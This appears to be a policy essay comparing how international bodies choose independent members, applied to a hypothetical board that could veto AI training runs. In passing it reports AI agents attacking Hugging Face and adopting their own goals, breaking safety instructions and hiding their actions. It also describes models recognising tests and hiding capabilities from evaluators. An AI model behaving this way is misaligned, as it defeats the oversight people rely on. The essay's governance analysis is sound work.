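None of the four is American, and no two work for the same firm. The panel could have had many more industry employees without breaking either limit in the resolution. If members should be independent of an industry as well as of individual companies, the rules need to limit how many members come from the industry as a whole, as the Oxford group proposed.

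Some of these people arguably belong on the panel, because they know how companies develop and test AI systems, and four members out of 40 cannot control a report. On a nine-member board, though, four would need only one more vote for a majority.

Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most that the limit on affiliation allows. These four members are Senegalese, Latvian, Egyptian and German.

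Counting members by citizenship also understates the importance of the United States to the panel. Only two members are American, but six others hold posts at universities in the United States, including the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These six are not American delegates, but the American government has some leverage over any who need a visa or federal research money. The IPCC publishes both the citizenship of its authors and the country where they work, and an AI authority should do the same for its members.

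### One end date and an earlier review

All 40 members of the UN panel on AI serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Because their terms end together, a single vote could replace everyone who knows how to produce the panel's report on time. Three-year terms may suit a fast-moving field, but the UN could have staggered them by giving half of the first members four years.

The resolution does not mention second terms, so it is unclear whether members have any reason to please the officials who will draw up the next list. Explicitly limiting members to one term would have removed that doubt.

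The panel's future may come into question sooner, because the resolution provides that the Assembly may decide during a review scheduled for 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. The panel's next annual report is due that May, so its members have to write it while governments that may dislike their findings are preparing to decide the panel's future. This puts pressure on the members as a group, much as the prospect of reappointment puts pressure on a judge. The pressure is probably mild, since membership is not a full-time career for most of the 40, but they may still want the panel to continue.

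### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, after three months of work, including a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. By then the members had elected two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The resolution requires one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

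Members have promised not to seek or accept instructions "from any Government or other source". According to the report, they had full discretion over its content. The editors answered to them on substance, although the UN University, a research institute within the UN system, managed the editors administratively. Nine staff from UN agencies also served as rapporteurs. This is substantial help from organisations with their own AI programmes, but there is no sign that they changed any findings.

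Members from the United States, China and Russia, and employees of several large AI developers, put their names to a report with several findings that would be unwelcome to powerful states or companies. Firms in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and the panel warned that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability. It also found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results.

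That is a good sign, but the report represents only a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. A member from a criticised country or company could privately reject a finding and still be named on the cover. According to The National, Ressa said the panel included only findings that had broad scientific consensus. Such a rule keeps out weak claims, but it can also keep out true ones that a few members do not want published, and readers can judge only the findings that were included.

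Tucker and colleagues criticised the report because they thought the panel had smoothed over the differences to be expected among 40 experts, despite its mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. They wanted the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions and set out competing views where members disagreed. Britain had already urged the panel in February to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish its procedures. Oweke explains that states left the rules of procedure to the panel because they could not agree on them.

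Tucker and colleagues also suspected that the research interests of the panel's most prominent members had shaped its choice of topics. They argued that frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. This claim is hard to assess, because the report does discuss deepfakes, mental health, jobs and human rights, and a panel might reasonably give more space to irreversible dangers. But the criticism shows how much the selection of experts matters even when nobody interferes with them, since 40 different people, equally competent and independent, might have ranked the risks differently.

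The report names the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder with roots in the technology industry. It does not give the amounts or conditions of their funding, or include members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stress that these gaps are not evidence of improper influence. They compare the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, where a committee reviews confidential declarations. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests but does not specify to whom, so the panel can comply without publishing the disclosures. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea itself.

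### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, is a stronger test because it concerns one company. It assesses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face about two months earlier. The panel released the text unedited so that it would be ready for world leaders gathering in New York. Finland and Norway launched their call for controls on frontier models there the same day.

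The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), names OpenAI and attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it would not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

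These findings were inconvenient for the whole industry, because other developers train agents in similar ways. The brief is therefore better evidence of the panel's independence than criticism of OpenAI alone would have been. No member works for OpenAI. Employees of Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, might not have minded seeing it criticised, but Microsoft is a large investor in it. A public record of which members drafted the brief and which withdrew would have shown whether employees of these companies took part. Neither the UN nor any government had to approve the text.

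Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary, and someone who funds a company may also want it scrutinised. Even so, published declarations would have let readers check the allegation and put the panel in a better position to answer it.

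The panel agreed on its brief within weeks, which is an achievement compared with the IPCC's cycle of several years. This shows that 40 people from 37 countries can agree quickly on a contentious technical question when governments do not have to approve each line, but not that they could decide whether to stop a training run, for which they might have only days. The panel could also leave disputed points out of the brief or word them loosely, whereas a board that must allow or forbid a run has to decide even when its members disagree.

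### National advisers and independent authors

The International AI Safety Report, which assesses the risks of general-purpose AI, handles nationality differently. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts, led by Bengio as chair, had full discretion over the content.

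Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). A government can therefore send someone it trusts to point out errors and explain how a finding will be received at home, but that person cannot block a sentence. The IPCC gives governments much more power at this stage because its summaries need their approval.

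| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How governments take part in selection | They nominate authors and elect the Bureau that chooses them | They may nominate members, and the Assembly appoints the whole list | They nominate advisers |
| Who controls the text | Authors, but governments approve the summary | The 40 members | Independent experts led by the chair |

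This arrangement makes national balance easy to achieve, because a country can have a representative without taking a seat from a better-qualified author, and adding another country does not enlarge the writing team. The same separation might work for an AI authority's technical assessments, with national advisers commenting on the evidence before independent members vote.

It also concentrates influence in the chair. If governments distrust the chair, a place on the advisory panel may not reassure them, just as Khrushchev did not think a single secretary-general could be fair to every bloc. This distrust matters less for a report, which governments are free to ignore, than it would for an authority with a safety veto. The authority's chair should therefore have one vote like everyone else and should not choose the other members.

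Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His standing in the field probably helps both, but his dual role means they are not fully independent checks on each other. If they agree about a danger, that may be partly because he led both discussions. An AI authority that wants a second opinion before stopping a run should get it from a group with a different chair and largely different members.

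## Whether states accept a safety veto from a body without their own nationals

The ITER fusion reactor in France shows that a state can accept a safety veto from a body without its own nationals. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are helping to pay for the reactor, although a French regulator can stop it and they have no say in who runs that regulator. Britain and Russia also stayed in the International Court of Justice system after losing their judges, but this is weaker evidence because every UN member belongs to the Court automatically.

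Having a national on the body may not be enough to secure a state's acceptance. The United States has opposed bodies that included Americans or would have given it a seat.

### ITER under French law

ITER is meant to show that fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could work on an industrial scale. The European Union pays almost half the construction cost, and the other six partners split the rest equally. All seven share control through the ITER Council, to which each appoints up to four representatives. The council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by votes weighted by contribution, but it must be unanimous to choose the director-general or set the total budget.

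The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires the project to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing (Article 14). The organisation's diplomatic immunities do not weaken this duty (Article 12). Any Council decision on these matters needs the agreement of Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community (Article 6), so the other six partners cannot vote to relax the rules, even if they all want to.

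In 2022 the regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), which has since merged with its technical institute to form the ASNR. Five commissioners led the ASN, each for a single six-year term. The French president chose three of them, and the heads of the two houses of parliament chose one each.

### The refusal of January 2022

ITER's vacuum vessel is a ring-shaped steel chamber, made of nine sectors, that will surround the hot fuel. In 2013 ASN set several "hold points", stages of construction that could not begin without its approval. One was the assembly of the reactor's core. ITER applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to reply. On 25 January 2022 ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused. He gave his reasons in a three-page letter, ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022):

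- **Radiation.** ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the design allowed for. Its radiation maps did not properly account for materials that become radioactive under neutron bombardment, so it had not shown that workers would be safe.
- **Weight.** The design of the radiation shielding was unfinished, and heavier shielding would put more load on the concrete slab under the reactor. ITER's structural model left out recent changes in weight. It also ignored damage that had already occurred, such as the slab coming away from some of its earthquake bearings.
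- **Accidents.** ITER was very unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release. Its structural model also omitted the most severe earthquake that the plant had to withstand.
- **Welding.** The first two sectors delivered to the site had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds might not work.

These problems were connected because adding shielding to protect workers could overload the slab. ASN had let ITER pour that part of the slab in 2014 but had asked it to prove, before installing any equipment, that the slab could carry the load. Doroszczuk now wanted a finished design and suggested a thorough review with outside contributors. He also urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the faulty sectors.

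### What the partners did

The partners did not publicly contest the decision or try to override the regulator. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, called such hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation. He understood the refusal as a ban on welding the first two sectors together, a step ITER considered irreversible, and said the schedule had not suffered so far. According to ITER (2022), the Council met in June, "took note" of the work to answer ASN's concerns, and asked to be kept informed. A press release is weak evidence of what governments said in private.

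ITER had meanwhile lowered the first sector into the reactor pit in May 2022, but in November it announced that it would have to remove it. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which help keep the reactor's magnets cold, had cracks up to 2.2 mm deep, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* (2022). Removing the sector also allowed ITER to correct its dimensions. In its report for 2022, ASN criticised "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults.

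ASN's refusal meant that ITER could not start welding the defective parts together by November, although ASN's letter did not mention the cracks. ITER might not have started by then anyway, because the second sector was still months from being ready.

In 2024 ITER presented a new plan to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using data from each phase of operation to justify the next. ASN thought this suited an experimental project, but warned that early design choices might later make it impossible to show that the next phase was safe. Under the plan, operation with the fuel mixture needed for full fusion power starts in 2039, four years later than previously scheduled, and ITER estimated the extra cost at €5 billion. The pandemic, the defects and design changes all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the delay the refusal caused.

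ITER resumed assembly in September 2024 and had installed six of the nine sector modules by late July 2026, according to ITER (2026). ASN expected a new application to lift the hold point that year. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, the director-general, Barabaschi (2025), claims that the project has re-established trust with the regulator. His paper also shows that all seven partners, including Russia, were still contributing more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine. Since October 2017, the agreement had allowed any partner except Euratom to give notice of withdrawal.

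### Why they accepted it, and how far an AI laboratory is similar

The partners knew what legal duties the future facility would have. France had defined them before ITER came into being, according to slides by ITER (2020). A government that disliked French nuclear law could have held out for another site. The danger was also limited, since a serious accident would mostly threaten ITER's workers and people living in the region. This gave France a good claim to decide and made it unlikely that the regulator would be too lenient.

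The French regulator also had nothing to gain for its own side by stopping the project. If a delay cost €100 million and the partners shared it in proportion to their construction costs, Europe would lose about €45 million and each of the others about €9 million. Some of the partners are rivals, but their rivalry does not extend to whether this machine gets finished.

A joint AI laboratory that several states paid for would resemble ITER in this last respect, since all of them would bear the loss from a stopped run. But AI has no settled body of law comparable to nuclear law, so the host's regulator would write many of the rules while applying them. Even established law can fit a new technology badly. In April 2026 the ASNR exempted ITER's vessel from pressure-equipment rules based on ordinary nuclear reactors, in which pressure is the main load. ITER (2026) explains that electromagnetic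 forces matter far more in its vessel. The vessel is still subject to nuclear safety oversight.

The danger from an AI laboratory might also reach far beyond the host state. The other partners would then worry that the host's regulator was too lenient, especially if the host expected to benefit most from the model. One solution is to let either the host's regulator or an international authority stop a run on its own. If each misses 20% of dangerous runs and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if each wrongly stops 10% of safe runs, together they stop 19%.

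The comparison fits competing national laboratories much less well. An American regulator that stopped a Chinese training run would help American developers, whatever its reasons. States generally seem warier of being outvoted on security. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites a study of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, which found that those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. Forethought describes its overview as a rough note that relies partly on language models, but the pattern is unsurprising.

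### The Baruch Plan and the fear of a hostile majority

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and license and inspect the rest. It would choose its staff for proven competence and, as far as possible, from many countries. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it.

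The Soviet Union wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons first. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council in March 1947 that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the proposed control body. He had some reason to think so, since when the Commission voted on its report the previous December, ten of its twelve members were in favour and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained.

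A Soviet member on the authority would not have solved this problem, because the same majority could always have outvoted that member. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, as it did again in 1960, when it proposed three secretaries-general.

But a veto might not have been enough either. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had nuclear weapons, which it would give up only once the controls worked. Similarly, a state that is behind in AI could object that a training veto introduced now might keep it behind. Giving its nationals more seats would not change that. Applying the strictest controls to the leading developers first might help, if their governments agreed.

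### A reserved seat at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, created by the 1982 Law of the Sea treaty, regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. The United States refused to sign the treaty, partly because it expected to have too little influence over the Authority's decisions. A 1994 agreement changed both the mining rules and the voting rules.

The Council of the International Seabed Authority has 36 members. Eighteen represent particular interests: four are large consumers of the minerals, four are large investors in seabed mining, four are major exporters and six are developing countries with special interests. States elect the other 18 for geographical balance. If the Council cannot reach consensus, most decisions on matters of substance need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any of four "chambers" can block them. The consumers, investors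 and exporters each form a chamber, and developing countries from the other groups form the fourth. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block a decision that nearly all the other members support.

The 1994 agreement also guaranteed a consumer seat to the country with the largest economy when the treaty came into force. That was the United States, which could have taken the seat by joining but still has not joined. The American government signed the 1994 agreement, which casts doubt on Forethought's tentative explanation that the country stayed out because developing countries refused to accept weighted voting. The Senate never gave the consent needed to join, and opponents there complained about payments to the Authority and a loss of sovereignty.

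Germany, Britain and other industrial states that had stayed out joined after 1994, so the changes probably helped. The mining rules also improved for them at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the voting rules mattered. The United States also had an alternative to joining, because it has had its own law for licensing seabed mining since 1980. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, including for areas outside national waters. A leading AI state would have an even better alternative, because it could keep training models at home.

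Chambers would protect the leading AI states less than they protect mineral consumers. If the United States and China were the only members of a chamber, a majority would require both of them. They could block a decision together, but neither could block one that the other supported.

### American opposition with a seat on offer

The United States voted against the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court in 1998. It signed in 2000 but told the UN in 2002 that it would not join. Its main objection was that the Court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, so American soldiers could face trial without their government's consent.

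Joining the Court would have let the United States nominate a judge, and it could probably have got one elected. But trials usually have only three judges, so an American judge would have had no part in most cases. The United States objected to the Court's power over American citizens, and putting an American on every panel would not have removed that objection.

A 2011 vote supports this reading. The United States joined the rest of the Security Council in referring Libya to the ICC, although the Court had no American judge. The resolution exempted personnel of other non-member states, including Americans, from the Court's jurisdiction over operations that the Council authorised in Libya. The American government was thus willing to let these judges try other countries' citizens.

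The United States also voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, although two of them were American. This is limited evidence, because the American government had not chosen those two. A government may care less about a member's nationality than about whether it trusts the person. Letting each leading state pick its own national might therefore make those states more likely to accept a safety veto, but it would make the members somewhat less independent.

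### Other ways to reassure a state

A state risks less by accepting a safety veto if the body's mandate is narrow. The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were among the first bodies to decide by majority vote. According to Forethought, states accepted this partly because the unions had little authority and partly because technical experts were more willing than diplomats to be outvoted. ASN could stop the assembly of ITER but could not choose the project's research programme or give a contract to a French company. An AI authority could likewise have the power to stop runs on specified safety grounds but not to decide who sells the finished model.

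Written reasons let a state check that the authority has kept to its mandate. ITER's partners could have their own engineers examine ASN's claims about the slab or the neutrons. The AI authority would sometimes have to withhold security details from the public, but it could show them to the state concerned. That state could also send observers without a vote, much like the national advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

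Appeal is harder to arrange, because a run that continues during an appeal may do the damage that the authority wanted to prevent. The stop should therefore stay in force until a separate tribunal rules, which it might have to do within perhaps two weeks. The tribunal could check whether the authority followed its rules and had evidence for its decision, without estimating the danger itself. ITER's partners accepted less than this in their agreement, which provides for mediation, and for arbitration only if both sides consent.

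The right to leave makes joining less risky, but it could also defeat the veto, because a state whose training run had been stopped might withdraw the next day and restart it. Under the ITER agreement, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a partner gives notice, a wait of one to two years if financial years follow the calendar. The partner still owes its share of the construction cost. An AI treaty with the same rule would bind a departing state for longer than most training runs last, but the veto would hold only if the state obeyed the treaty while waiting to leave.

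These measures answer different objections, and a national on the body helps with only some of them.

| A state's objection | Would a national on the body help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The members do not understand our laboratories | Yes, by explaining how they work | A hearing for the state's own experts |
| Our rivals will judge us unfairly | Partly, because a national can challenge weak arguments but has only one vote | Neutral members, written reasons and an appeal |
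| A majority could overrule us on a vital interest | Hardly, unless the vote is close | A narrower mandate, or a national veto that would undo the safety veto |
| Members could pass on our secrets | No, and a rival's national on the body makes it worse | Testing on the developer's premises, with limits on who sees the model |
| Controls would keep us behind | No | Stricter controls on the leading developers first |
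| No foreign body should have power over us | No | Enforcement by the state's own regulator |

Trump made the last objection in September 2026 when he rejected international control of AI. A government that holds this view might still agree to common safety standards if its own regulator enforced them and foreign observers could see the evidence. As in the ITER arrangement, the host state's regulator would hold the veto. However, each regulator would decide whether to stop its own country's developers, and foreign observers could report a bad decision but not reverse it.

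## The rules compared on a nine-member AI safety board

Several published plans would give an international body power over AI training. They leave the decisions to governments, and their membership rules include no test of technical merit for the people who vote.

### What published plans require of members

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Five of the 15 seats on the agency's Executive Council go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. All the treaty's parties elect members to the other ten by geography for two-year terms. The Executive Council appoints a Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her at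 any time by a two-thirds vote. The article that creates these posts sets no qualifications for Council members or the Director-General.

The Director-General can change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council needs ten members present to act, so any six members, such as the five permanent members and one other, could make the change lapse by staying away.

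*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a related draft that starts with a Council of two members, the United States and China. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors representing each of the two governments must approve in writing before work starts. A technical body can then pause a run that shows worrying behaviour, but each Council member may veto its decisions. Read literally, this lets either government cancel a pause imposed on its own developer. The fixed limit makes the plan less dependent on good judges, since an inspector can count operations without estimating the danger, but somebody still has to revise the limit as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026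 and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in the 1960s. Governors would represent the countries that invest, and votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founding members would share 15%, countries that obey the rules would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

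Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major ones, including when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). Stopping a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently do it alone, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes. That is 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone, so the only remaining check on major decisions would be the founding members' agreement.

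The only job the plan gives experts is to decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. The author accepts American dominance because the US probably wouldn't take part without it. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says they have become more hesitant about the whole idea.

Two plans from 2026 tie seats to expertise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body of five to seven people to judge whether AI companies can show who is able to stop their systems. One seat goes to AI safety research, and others to law or supervision, institutional investment, an industry that uses AI, and a field such as public health with long experience of accountability. No laboratory or fund that the body judges gets a seat. Members serve three years, and only their fellow members can remove them. The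 body's only power is to publish its opinions.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes a veto body of eight to ten members for a research institution. Researchers elect two or three of them, affected communities appoint another two or three, and the law and ethics faculties and professional organisations choose the rest. No single group chooses a majority. An international authority could adopt the same feature, although states would bargain over who chooses the members much harder than faculties would.

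Other initiatives are less specific about members, or leave decisions to states. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall says that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Its Council will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog contrasts bodies that get their authority from treaties with technical organisations that get it from expertise. A safety authority would need both treaties and expertise. None of these plans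 for states combines a veto with a merit test for the people who use it.

### The cases side by side

Existing bodies have more detailed rules. The table covers the inspectors and report authors as well as the boards and courts.

| Body | Who nominates | Who screens | Who selects | Term and renewal | Nationals in their own state's cases | Evidence on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN senior staff | Governments, often by custom | No independent panel | Secretary-general | Varies | No general bar | Powerful states hold more posts than merit seems to explain |
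| International Court of Justice | National groups of jurists | Nobody | General Assembly and Security Council | Nine years, renewable | They sit, and the other side may add a judge | Judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time |
| UN Human Rights Committee | The candidate's own state | Nobody | States in the treaty | Four years, renewable | They withdraw | Members from rich democracies sided with governments more often in asylum cases |
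| EU Court of Justice | Each government, one name | Article 255 panel | EU governments, unanimously | Six years, renewable | They may sit | Governments accepted every rejection, but secret votes hide any bias |
| European Court of Human Rights | Each government, three names | Advisory Panel, then a parliamentary committee | Parliamentary Assembly | Nine years, single since 2010 | They normally sit | Judges favoured their home states less once renewal ended |
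| International Criminal Court | Each member state, one name | Advisory committee, not binding | Member states, by two-thirds | Nine years, single | No automatic bar in the Statute | Governments trade votes, and data on judges' bias are thin |
| WTO Appellate Body | Governments | No independent panel | WTO members, by consensus | Four years, renewable once | They could sit | One state blocked a second term over rulings |
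| IAEA inspectors | Director general | The inspected state, which can refuse | Director general | Staff contracts | The state can refuse anyone | Iran removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors there |
| ECB governors | Their own country | No EU panel | Their own country | At least five years, usually renewable | They vote when their turn comes | Weak early signs of regional influence, and votes are secret |
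| ECB Executive Board | EU governments | European Parliament and Governing Council give opinions | EU leaders, by qualified majority | Eight years, single | They vote | Votes are secret |
| French nuclear regulator (ITER) | French president and heads of parliament | No say for ITER's other partners | The same office-holders | Six years, single | ITER's other partners have no seats | It refused to let ITER assemble the reactor's core |
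| IPCC authors | Governments and observer organisations | National focal points, for government nominees | Elected Bureau | One assessment | No bar | Governments approve the summaries line by line |
| UN panel on AI | Applicants themselves, and states | Three UN bodies | Secretary-general proposes, General Assembly appoints | Three years, no rule on renewal | No bar | It criticised powerful companies, but has not published members' interests |

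The last column does not support a ranking of these bodies, because they differ in several rules at once and researchers have measured different things. The International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, for example, differ in their cases and in who elects their judges, as well as in their terms. The European Court is the only body in the table that can be compared before and after one of these rules changed. The table also shows that governments or politicians nearly always choose the people who make binding decisions. The main exception is the Caribbean Court of Justice, where an independent commission appoints all the judges except the president.

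### When stopping is correct

Suppose nine members vote on a training run that is in fact dangerous, and it takes five votes to stop it. Each member judges rightly with probability q, independently of the others. There are C(9, k) ways to choose which k members vote to stop, so the chance that the board stops the run is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

C(9, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ᵏ.

With q = 0.8, the chance of exactly five votes to stop is 0.066, of six 0.176, of seven 0.302, of eight 0.302 and of nine 0.134. The chance of at least five is therefore 0.98. With q = 0.65 it is only 0.83, so merit matters a good deal even when nobody is biased.

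If two members are delegates of governments that want the run to continue, and they vote that way whatever the evidence, at least five of the other seven must vote to stop it. The chance of that is 0.85 (0.275 for exactly five votes, 0.367 for six and 0.210 for seven). With four such delegates, all five other members must vote to stop, and the chance falls to 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

Two delegates therefore reduce the board's chance of stopping the dangerous run about as much as cutting the accuracy of all nine members from 0.8 to two-thirds. Two independent members who guessed at random would do less harm, since the board would then stop the run with probability 0.95. A state that insists on having a national on the board does less harm by sending a mediocre scientist with a free vote than an excellent one who follows instructions.

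### When continuing is correct

If the run is safe, a competent member votes to continue with probability 0.8. The delegates still always vote to continue, which is now the correct vote.

| Delegates who always vote to continue | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of allowing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |
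| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Delegates are hard to detect from the board's record because a board with delegates lets more dangerous runs through but stops fewer safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 runs are dangerous, a board with no delegates lets about two of them through and stops about 18 safe runs, making about 20 mistakes. A board with two delegates lets 15 dangerous runs through and stops four safe ones, making 19 mistakes. The board with delegates makes slightly fewer mistakes, but if letting a dangerous run through does 100 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, its mistakes do about seven times as much harm in total. An auditor would have to weigh the two kinds of error separately, and would rarely learn which of the stopped runs had been safe.

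The votes of delegates from rival states can partly cancel out. If two delegates always vote to continue and two always vote to stop, the other five members decide, and they are right 94% of the time whether the run is dangerous or safe. That is better than having two delegates on one side only, at least for dangerous runs, but worse than having no delegates. A rival's delegates might also vote to stop only when the developer is foreign.

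### Shared training and shared employers

The figures so far assume that members make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for AI. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) points out that a few companies control much of the expertise, the computing power and access to the most advanced systems. He concludes that governments should build many connected centres of expertise before they consider a single global institution.

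Suppose four of the nine members learned to evaluate models at the same company and always reach the same verdict. They have no bias, and each is right 80% of the time, like everyone else. If the four recognise the danger, they need only one more vote, which they almost always get. If they miss it, all five of the others must vote to stop. The overall chance is

0.8 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 0.2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.87,

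compared with 0.98 for nine independent members. The same figure holds for safe runs, so in this example shared training makes both errors more common. Delegates who always vote to continue make only one of them more common.

Members can also make the same mistake without having met, because they all rely on the same test. In one hypothetical case, a dangerous model hides what it can do 10% of the time, and all nine members then vote to continue. In the other 90% of cases, each member is right with probability 0.89, which keeps everyone's overall accuracy at 0.8. The board's accuracy falls to about 0.90. Adding members of any nationality could not raise it further, because they would rely on the same test. This is a practical concern, since the UN panel found that leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The board would need a second team that tests models by a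 different method.

Discussion before the vote also makes members less independent, but it can make each of them more accurate, because a member who has noticed a flaw in a test can tell the others. However, members may defer to a famous colleague instead of following the evidence.

### How a government gains votes under state nomination and reserved seats

A government that wants to prevent the board from ever stopping its developers needs five votes, though four already let two in three dangerous runs continue. It may not need to win all of those votes, because if a stop takes five votes however many members are present, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote to continue. Two vacancies, or two members without visas, would cut the chance of stopping a dangerous run to 0.85. Counting only the members who vote would prevent this, but a minimum attendance rule could reintroduce the problem,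 as it does in the superintelligence agency draft.

Under state nomination, member states elect nine countries to the board, and each country appoints its own member. A leading AI state begins with one delegate, and the chance of a stop is 0.94. It then offers other governments early access to models, or a supply of chips, in return for support on the board. If two governments agree, the chance of a stop falls to 0.66, and if four agree, the state can always block one. Staggered terms do not help much, because a delegate's vote changes as soon as the government's position does. The state can form a coalition within weeks, whereas it would need four or five years to win five staggered seats held by independent members.

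Under the second scheme, the treaty reserves three seats for leading AI states and six for regions. This matches the one-third share that the superintelligence agency draft gives powerful states. The AI states may oppose each other in a dispute over a single run, but all three may want less when the board decides how much evidence every developer must supply. They then start with three of the five votes they need, and they can't lose their seats in an election.

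They can look for the other two votes in the regional groups, which are easier to influence than the whole membership. At the International Criminal Court, Eastern Europe has 20 of the 125 member states. If such a group agreed on its candidate by majority, 11 governments could in effect decide a seat that would otherwise need the votes of 84, two-thirds of the members. The Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (2026) elected Italy and Russia to four-year seats for large mineral consumers "subject to the understandings reached in the regional and interest groups". Such understandings can help states avoid a long contest, but they move part of the choice into smaller meetings, where a powerful government has fewer others to persuade.

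### How a government gains votes under screening and an independent search

Under screened nomination, each government proposes three people, an expert panel removes anyone unqualified, and member states choose from the rest. This prevents a government from sending an obedient official who knows nothing about AI, but the government can still look for three experts who sincerely think that most runs are safe and nominate them, and all three can pass the screening.

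Such members are less harmful than delegates because evidence can still persuade them. Suppose allied governments fill five seats with optimists who recognise a dangerous run 60% of the time, and the other four members recognise it 80% of the time. The board then stops the run with probability 0.89, compared with 0.85 when it has only two delegates, even though the optimists hold a majority. If the five recognise a dangerous run only half the time, the probability drops to 0.81. Screening thus limits what a government gains from each seat, but not the number of seats its allies can fill. A government can also influence the board through the screening panel. If its allies appoint most of the screeners, those screeners can reject strict candidates as unqualified and leave member states to choose among lenient ones.

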